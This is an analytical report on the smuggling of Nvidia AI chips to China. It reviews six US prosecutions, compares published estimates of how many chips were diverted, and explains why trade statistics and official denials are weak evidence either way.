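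American prosecutors have to prove more than those in Singapore, who need to show only that a defendant lied to a supplier. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law in these cases, they must show that the defendant sent controlled goods abroad without a required licence and knew this was unlawful. The destination is central because sending H100s to Malaysia for use there needed no licence before November 2026. A conspiracy charge requires an agreement to break the law but not a successful delivery, so a jury can convict people whose chips never reached China.

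### The guilty pleas in Texas

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The pleas became public in December, when the government announced Operation Gatekeeper. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

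At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $160 million would buy about 4,300 chips. Not all of them reached China, because the sum includes failed attempts, and some chips went to Hong Kong and other places that the department did not name. CyberScoop reports that, according to the plea agreement, Hao Global sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses, but this does not show how many chips arrived.

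The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the wider investigation. The department did not say how much of this was connected to Hsu.

The same announcement covered two men who had only been accused. Prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to violate export controls. They charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who said the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. After the authorities detained a shipment, Yuan allegedly discussed giving them false information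 about the customer.

The department's account does not mention any Southeast Asian country, so the best-established of the six cases is not evidence for the Southeast Asian route. A search of trade data for servers going to Malaysia might miss shipments like Gong's, which allegedly went to China and Hong Kong as computer parts.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court had scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. A month before that date, BIS opened a path to licensed sales of the H200, one of the two chips he had smuggled. His offence was exporting without a licence, so the change does not undo it, but it might have given his lawyers an argument for a lighter sentence.

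### Supermicro and the $2.5 billion figure

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme in four steps.

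1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false documents so that Supermicro would accept Company-1 as the end user.
3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there.
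4. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Company-1, an intermediary, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Most headlines use this figure, but prosecutors have given a value for the servers that went to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, describes a "$2.5bn scheme to divert Nvidia-powered servers", which readers could easily take to mean that $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

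The $510 million figure covers about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted much longer, so it isn't an estimate of the total either. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China overall. By their account, the true value is between $510 million and $2.5 billion. The $510 million alone would buy about 1,700 servers at $300,000 each, with 13,600 chips. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would fit that sum only if each cost more than $500,000, as some Blackwell servers might.

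A case in Taiwan shows that purchases can far exceed diversions. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips (57 per cent) had entered China. There is no reason to expect the same share at Company-1 or to assume a share of 100 per cent.

The three weeks for which prosecutors gave a value were the last before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance deadline. Honest buyers also had reason to hurry then, so the timing does little to support the allegation.

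Much of the evidence is in encrypted messages between the defendants, Company-1's executives and brokers with customers in China. According to the indictment, they discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance staff. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors about whether the servers were still in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025. If the allegation is true, that count does not prove the hardware was there.

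A court filing showed on 9 October 2026 that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains a fugitive.

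Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's guilty plea makes Liaw's position harder, mainly because Sun could testify about who gave the orders, but it does not prove the case against Liaw. Sun admitted agreeing with at least one other person to break the law, who could have been a broker or an executive at Company-1. A jury would still have to decide what Liaw himself knew, since a sales executive could have pushed a huge order through without knowing that the customer was lying about it. The messages would be the obvious place to look for evidence of what he knew.

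Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and prosecutors describe Supermicro's compliance team as a target of the deception. Supermicro was still conducting an internal investigation in May 2026, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). It had also received a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Two exporters near Los Angeles

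The first of the six cases was much smaller. In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, whose company, ALX Solutions, was based in El Monte, California. The complaint accuses them of exporting controlled chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China from October 2022 to July 2025. The shipments allegedly included H100s, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. ALX Solutions was founded in 2022, shortly after the United States introduced its chip controls, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

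The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* cites export records of at least 21 shipments from ALX to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of these companies had paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024.

This is suspicious but not conclusive. Freight forwarders move other people's goods, so they would not normally pay for the chips, and a Chinese company might have been paying for hardware to use in a Malaysian data centre. Such a purchase would have needed a licence from November 2023 onwards, but it would not show that the chips had gone to China. The evidence about the chips' destination came from the defendants' phones, which agents seized in a search shortly before the arrests. The phones reportedly contained messages about sending controlled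 chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. ALX had also allegedly put a false description on a shipment in December 2024.

Geng and Yang did not enter pleas at their first hearing. The judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang. The arraignment was to follow in September 2025.

The second company, EarthMade Computer, is also in the Los Angeles area. FBI officials and prosecutors announced the arrest of its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million of servers to China. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore from 2023 to 2024. Lui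 faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to carry servers and have no obvious reason to buy hundreds of them. Because the transfers came from Malaysia, a bank looking for payments from China would not have noticed them.

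Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, to be sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Kovar reports that an alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If prosecutors can prove this conversation happened, it would link a specific order to a Chinese buyer, which import totals cannot do. The reported conversation also suggests that someone in the Malaysian government was asking about particular machines.

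The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers with 8,500 chips, if each had eight.

An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". Kovar, describing the indictment, mentions only a buyer based in China, which could be a private company or a government body. Kovar called Lui for comment shortly after Lui's arrest but reached an answering machine.

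### The Florida case

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida announced charges against Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Ho and Li allegedly controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa property business in name only, which the group used as a front to buy chips. Raymond allegedly supplied some of the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. All four face a charge of conspiring to violate export controls, along with other charges that vary by defendant.

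The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four planned exports through Malaysia and Thailand. Two succeeded, sending 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The government wants the court to order the forfeiture of the H200s.

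Prosecutors rely on false shipping papers, fake contracts and more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. If the transfers paid only for the A100s, the buyers spent a little under $10,000 per chip. The 400 chips would fill only 50 servers, but the distinction between completed and attempted exports is much clearer than in the Texas case.

Selling chips to a company in Tampa is legal, so prosecutors must show that Raymond knew the chips would go to China without a licence. The same issue could arise for any American supplier. Raymond's charges cover two of the alleged exports and Ho's cover all four, so the jury may have to decide separately what each man knew about each shipment.

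SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Li allegedly boasted that his father had done the same work for the Chinese Communist Party. Even if he made it, a boast to business partners is poor evidence that the party was involved in the shipments.

### Servers ordered for Thailand

The remaining case concerns chips that apparently never left their supplier. In March 2026 prosecutors accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. The US Department of Justice says 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China.

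A company's compliance controls stopped the order, and Gerut reports that an attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off federal law enforcement. This supports Nvidia's claim that its own checks have led to prosecutions, at least in one case.

In the messages, Zheng allegedly told Kelly, who was drafting a pitch for new partners in March 2024, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Kelly replied that they had already told other people, and Zheng allegedly answered that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them. In fact, such conversations are often the main evidence in a conspiracy case.

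A judge ordered Zheng held without bail, while Kelly and English surrendered to the authorities. English's lawyer declined to comment, and Kelly did not respond to Fortune. As of May 2026, the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

### What started the cases, and how long they took

| Case | Bought, ordered or attempted | Said to have gone to China | Time from last dated shipment or order to charges |
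|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | Not stated | Tens of millions of dollars | About 1 month |
| Florida | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and 10 systems with H100s | 400 A100s | 10 months |
| Texas (Hsu) | At least $160 million | Not stated separately | 5 months, to guilty plea |
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion | At least $510 million, in about three weeks | 10 months |
| EarthMade | More than $300 million | More than $300 million | At least 21 months |
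| Orders for Thailand | $170 million in the first order | Nothing | 29 months |

No published account describes a case that began with national trade statistics. The accounts clearly explain the origin of only the Thailand case, which began with a tip-off from the companies, so it is possible that a jump in exports drew an investigator's attention to one of the others. To charge someone, prosecutors would still have needed to know who ordered a particular shipment and what that person believed about its destination, and monthly export totals do not include that information.

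The ALX case comes closest to relying on trade data, because investigators used the company's export records. These name the exporter and the recipient, so investigators could check each recipient against ALX's payments. They could not have done this with published trade totals.

Payments and messages appear in most of the cases. Payments can connect a shipment to a Chinese buyer even when the paperwork names a company in Malaysia, and messages can help prove that the seller knew this. Seized goods are the best evidence of what someone was about to export, but those chips did not reach China. Apart from EarthMade's 27 servers, the public accounts contain little direct evidence that particular machines arrived there.

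If a court excluded messages from a seized phone, prosecutors could still show what a company shipped and who paid, but they might struggle to prove intent. It is unclear whether the ruling that EconoTimes mentions concerned this kind of evidence.

The delays in the table run from the last shipment or order, so they understate how long enforcement took. ALX's alleged exports began 34 months before the arrests, and some of EarthMade's allegedly took place in 2023, almost three years or more before the indictment. Gerut quotes the lawyer David Rybicki as saying that most such investigations take years. The Texas and Florida cases, the only two in which agents seized chips, moved more quickly. When charges come a year or two after a shipment, investigators can usually establish where the hardware went but can't recover it.

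### Why charged cases are a poor guide to how common smuggling is

The guilty pleas establish that people have smuggled advanced Nvidia chips out of the United States, but they are little help in estimating how many others have done so, because nobody knows what share of smuggling groups investigators catch. Six cases would imply about twelve groups if investigators catch half of them, and about 120 if they catch one in twenty.

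The cases are also a selective sample. Nearly all the defendants lived in the United States or worked for an American company, where the FBI could search offices, seize phones and make arrests. A group that bought servers from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and paid through Hong Kong might violate the same US law without involving anyone American police could arrest. Even an indicted defendant can remain out of reach, as Chang has. The charged cases may also be atypical in their methods, since careful smugglers are presumably harder to catch than those who discuss embargo violations on WeChat.

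Recent smuggling is bound to be missing from these cases. If charges take between ten months and two and a half years, most shipments from the summer of 2026 would not have led to public cases by December. The reported obstruction at the Commerce Department in 2025 could have delayed or ended other cases.

The combined value of the six cases depends mostly on how the Supermicro case is counted. If the total includes the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent, it is roughly $3 billion, and Supermicro accounts for more than four-fifths of it. If it includes only the $510 million that prosecutors say reached China in those three weeks, it is closer to $1 billion, even if all of Hsu's $160 million of chips arrived. When the Commerce and Justice departments referred to allegations of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors", they must have been counting Company-1's purchases or assuming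 that far more than $510 million of them went to China.

The departments also pointed to an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties since the Biden administration, but this is even less informative about Nvidia chips. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology in the year to May 2026. Two cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips account for 83 per cent of that: $252 million from Applied Materials, for shipping chip-making equipment, and $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, for transferring chip-design technology.

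The government could bring more cases in 2028 even if fewer chips were reaching China, because it may have more people looking for violations. The administration asked Congress for 1,077 export-control positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce.

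## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Criminal cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discover. Journalists and researchers have tried to estimate the rest by studying the market inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and dealers have to advertise to find customers. Their estimates for 2024 range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

### Sellers, contracts and tenders in China

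Press reports in 2023 described sales of tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that dealers could have stocked before the October 2022 ban. By the summer of 2024 the market looked much bigger. In July The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online and contacted 25, many of whom were selling dozens of chips a month. In August The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which summarises these investigations.

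The same month, The Information, which had interviewed eight smugglers and reviewed procurement documents, described an order for about 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Grunewald and Fist (2025) retell the case in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. A company in eastern China went to a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

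The reporters saw advertisements, and in some cases documents, but most of the quantities they reported came from the sellers. Dealers have a good reason to exaggerate their stock, because buyers who want thousands of chips look for large suppliers. The individual deals that Epoch AI takes from press reports range from a student with six A100s to a broker with 4,800 chips, and add up to only about 9,300 chips. Grunewald and Fist write that six news outlets had reported smuggling "totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips" in 2024. The upper part of that range depends on extrapolation, or on guesses such as a Chinese start-up founder's claim to the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country.

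In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had entered China in the about three months after the US restricted the H20 in April. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI says press reports on this market rely on interviews, sales contracts and photographs of chips inside China. Contracts are better evidence than dealers' statements, but they do not prove that every chip arrived.

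The $1 billion is what buyers in China paid, so it includes the dealers' markup. Epoch AI converts it into about 24,000 chips by assuming that a little over half were B200s. Multiplying this quarterly figure by four would give a misleading yearly total, because the H20 ban had just cut off the main legal supply. The $1 billion comes from one newspaper's investigation, though other writers now cite it routinely. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it when proposing a way to locate chips by radio.

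Estimates based on public tenders are much smaller. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars. These records are more reliable than advertisements because universities have little reason to invent purchases, but private companies do not have to publish tenders, even for large purchases. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 450 chips.

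Some chips on sale in China are resold abroad. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of these companies says it got the chips from Malaysia.

### How researchers arrived at 140,000 chips

In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying these averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips.

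This number is uncertain because only some sellers on one of the sites gave quantities, several dealers may have been offering the same servers, and the researchers expected some listings to be fake. They called the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and used it mainly as evidence that a market existed.

The central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 comes from a simulation that repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. The estimate combines two ways of smuggling.

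1. In the reseller route, dealers in China get chips through shell companies abroad. The researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
2. In the cloud route, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys openly and sends part of its stock to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them.
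3. They gave a 75 per cent chance that only the reseller route was in use and a 20 per cent chance that both were. The remaining 5 per cent covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

The reseller route largely determines the central figure, and a hand calculation comes close to it. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges (the square root of the product of the lowest and highest values) are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer per year. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips.

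| Change to the reseller calculation | Chips in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Both inputs at their midpoints | 118,000 |
| Fewest dealers (38) | 59,000 |
| Most dealers (150) | 235,000 |
| Lowest sales per dealer (204 a year) | 15,000 |
| Highest sales per dealer (12,000 a year) | 906,000 |

The estimate therefore depends far more on the number of chips per dealer than on the number of dealers, but the evidence for chips per dealer is the weakest of any input. By the researchers' count, press reports implied that the average dealer sold about 200 chips a year. They used this figure as the low end of their range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. If the average in the press reports were right, the total would be about 15,000 chips instead of 140,000, although a few big dealers can account for most of a market.

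The cloud route might have deserved more weight. Most of the chips in the allegations about Supermicro's customer and Megaspeed, which became public later, supposedly went through large companies that presented themselves as ordinary buyers. But much of that alleged traffic occurred in 2025, so it does not show that the estimate for 2024 was too low.

Grunewald and Fist also argue that Southeast Asia could not have needed as many chips as Singapore's 18 per cent share of Nvidia's revenue suggests. This argument fails because the 18 per cent is based on where customers were billed, but the simulation does not use that figure.

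In October 2023, the same researchers' best guess was that hundreds of chips, or possibly the low thousands, would be smuggled that year (CNAS 2023). They gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for 2024 was eleven times that figure.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips with the combined calculating speed of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

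Epoch AI made two calculations and combined them. One starts with chips that allegedly left the legitimate supply chain.

1. Epoch AI added up the public allegations and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 80,000 of the chips and Megaspeed for 50,000.
2. It reduced the total to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China. For example, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers had arrived, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then took off roughly another 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting.
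3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that becomes public, for which its middle value was about 25 per cent.

Using the middle value at each step reduces the 282,000 to about 153,000 and then raises it to about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this calculation. The rough middle-value method also shows that the last step affects the result most.

| Share of smuggling that became public | H100-equivalents smuggled |
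|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled AI chips is detected. Epoch AI based its assumed share partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent. It also argued that the share should be higher than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender usually exposes earlier shipments.

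The share of smuggling that is detected could be even higher, because two very large cases make up almost nine-tenths of the total, and large schemes are presumably easier to notice than small ones. A detection rate of 25 per cent implies undetected smuggling equal to three more Supermicro cases. That is possible, but tax evasion is weak evidence for it.

Later allegations, however, suggest that Epoch AI's list of allegations was incomplete. The $300 million EarthMade case became public only in October 2026. In November, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cited a report by The Information that Alice Huang had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. The claim comes from two people who know her, and the total may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If it is even roughly right, Epoch AI's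 list was far from complete.

In its list, Epoch AI also treats some uncertain evidence as firm. It counts all $390 million of servers in the Singapore fraud cases as about 15,600 diverted H100s, at $25,000 each. Singapore's prosecutors have not said that the servers contained H100s or reached China, and the defendants have not been convicted. These chips are only about 6 per cent of the total. Megaspeed's 50,000 chips are a larger source of uncertainty, because they make up nearly 40 per cent of the H100-equivalents on the list and may all have been in a warehouse.

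Epoch AI's other calculation, based on resale inside China, largely follows Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI uses the same range for the number of dealers in 2024, a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, and generally the same range for sales per dealer. It assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and scales up the total to cover the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

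Epoch AI combined the two calculations by averaging their random results, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. This makes the final range look more certain than it is. Its lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either calculation (180,000 and 230,000), because a low result in one is usually averaged with a higher result in the other. That would be reasonable if the errors in the two calculations were independent, but both use some of the same press cases.

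ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria projected smuggling in 2025 from the CNAS figure for 2024. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
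|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The central figures are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work. ChinaTalk's range is also surprisingly narrow for a projection based on such an uncertain number.

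A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese companies needed for their work and also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but admitted that this involved a lot of guessing. This estimate is a check on the total but not on the smuggled part, because removing all the smuggled chips would lower the total by several hundred thousand and still leave it well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

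### How $4 billion of chips can disappear in trade statistics

At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion to $4.2 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in fiscal 2025, which nearly matches calendar 2024. The smuggled chips would account for 3 to 4 per cent of that revenue, so Nvidia could lose track of them and still know where nearly all its products were.

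Customs officers mostly see servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. The 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers. At $300,000 each, the servers would be worth about $5.3 billion, or $440 million a month. If each weighs 130 kilograms, the year's supply would weigh about 2,300 tonnes without packaging. A large cargo plane carries roughly 100 tonnes, so 23 flights could deliver them all.

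The estimated monthly value of smuggling from all countries, $440 million, is smaller than ordinary errors and fluctuations in the trade statistics. The two published totals for Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 differ by more than that amount. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts world imports of AI-related goods at $24.2 billion in January 2022 and $20 billion in February. That drop of about $4 billion, which came before the AI boom began, was more than nine times the smuggling estimate.

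The smuggled servers would also not appear in trade data as an unexplained surplus. Suppose Malaysia imports 1,000 servers and a smuggler sends 100 of them to China labelled as toys, a trick some sellers described to reporters. Taiwan records 1,000 servers exported, Malaysia records 1,000 imported, and nobody records the 100 as servers again. The statistics would be the same if all 1,000 had stayed in Malaysia, so finding no discrepancy in them doesn't indicate whether any servers were smuggled.

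Trade data can still cast doubt on the highest estimates. The top of the CNAS range, close to 800,000 chips, would cost $20 billion or more, over four times the reported value of Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia in 2024. Smugglers would have needed many other routes of similar size. Even the central estimate would have made up most of the shipments to Malaysia if all the chips had gone through there, so it is plausible only if smugglers used several countries.

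Chinese customs data are more useful, but the gap Juniewicz found for servers from Malaysia totals only $3.2 billion for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI's central estimate for those years is 466,000 chips, which would cost about $14 billion at $30,000 each. Even if smuggling explained the entire gap, it would account for less than a quarter of that amount.

### The case that smuggling is insignificant

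In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion". This claim was already hard to defend, because there was evidence of diversion, though not proof. Singapore had charged three men over servers that might contain Nvidia chips, The Information had described the order for 2,400 H100s, and Nvidia had reportedly asked Dell and Supermicro to check on their customers.

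Alan Hao Hsu's guilty plea in Texas later that year covered exports that continued until May 2025, the month Huang spoke. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a data centre in Shanghai. Huang might have meant only that Nvidia's own checks had found nothing, but the Malaysian broker had prepared for such checks.

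Nvidia had a lot to gain from the denial, because it was lobbying to sell more chips to China and earns the same from a chip whether or not the buyer smuggles it. The company has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". This is also plausible, because smuggling can lead the US to restrict sales to whole countries, as happened in Southeast Asia in November 2026. But the risk of such restrictions also gives Nvidia a reason to play down any smuggling it fails to prevent.

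David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that advanced chips come in large server racks, which officials can easily visit and count. Size does make hardware harder to hide. Grunewald notes that the Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would have needed over 100 megawatts to run them, while all of Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred. Anyone who checked the electricity supply could have questioned the order before the servers left.

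Counting chips works only if it is repeated and the results are published. In late 2025, Nvidia counted Megaspeed's hardware and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Jensen Huang later said the company had "counted every one", but Nvidia has not published the number it found in warehouses. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

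Most of the hardware in the smuggling estimates also consists of eight-chip servers, which a few people can load onto a truck. Smugglers can move even larger systems, if the 72-chip Gigabyte system reportedly found in Shanghai was really there. Sacks was defending an administration that had just withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule and wanted to sell more American chips abroad, a policy that is much easier to justify if inspectors can reliably find every rack.

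Grunewald and Fist also have an interest in the size of the estimate, because a large one supports their recommendations to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million and pay whistleblowers. But they published their assumptions, so a reader who thinks 1,560 chips per dealer is too many can use a lower number. Neither Huang nor Sacks offered a figure that anyone could check in this way.

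Nvidia has also argued that smuggled systems are a bad investment because it does not service or support them. A company with 2,000 smuggled chips cannot send a faulty one back to Nvidia, and one failure can interrupt a training run across the whole cluster. Some Chinese buyers evidently thought the chips were worth it anyway. The 2,400 H100s cost $50,000 each, about a third more than the price per chip in a $300,000 server.

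Grunewald also cites Chinese financing filings that indicate Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers reportedly belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, a leading AI developer was willing to rely on servers without Nvidia's support.

The lack of support is better evidence of how useful the smuggled chips are than of how many there are. Epoch AI counts every smuggled chip at its full rated speed. If a tenth of them were broken or waiting for spare parts, the 660,000 H100-equivalents it estimates would provide only as much computing power as 594,000 working ones.
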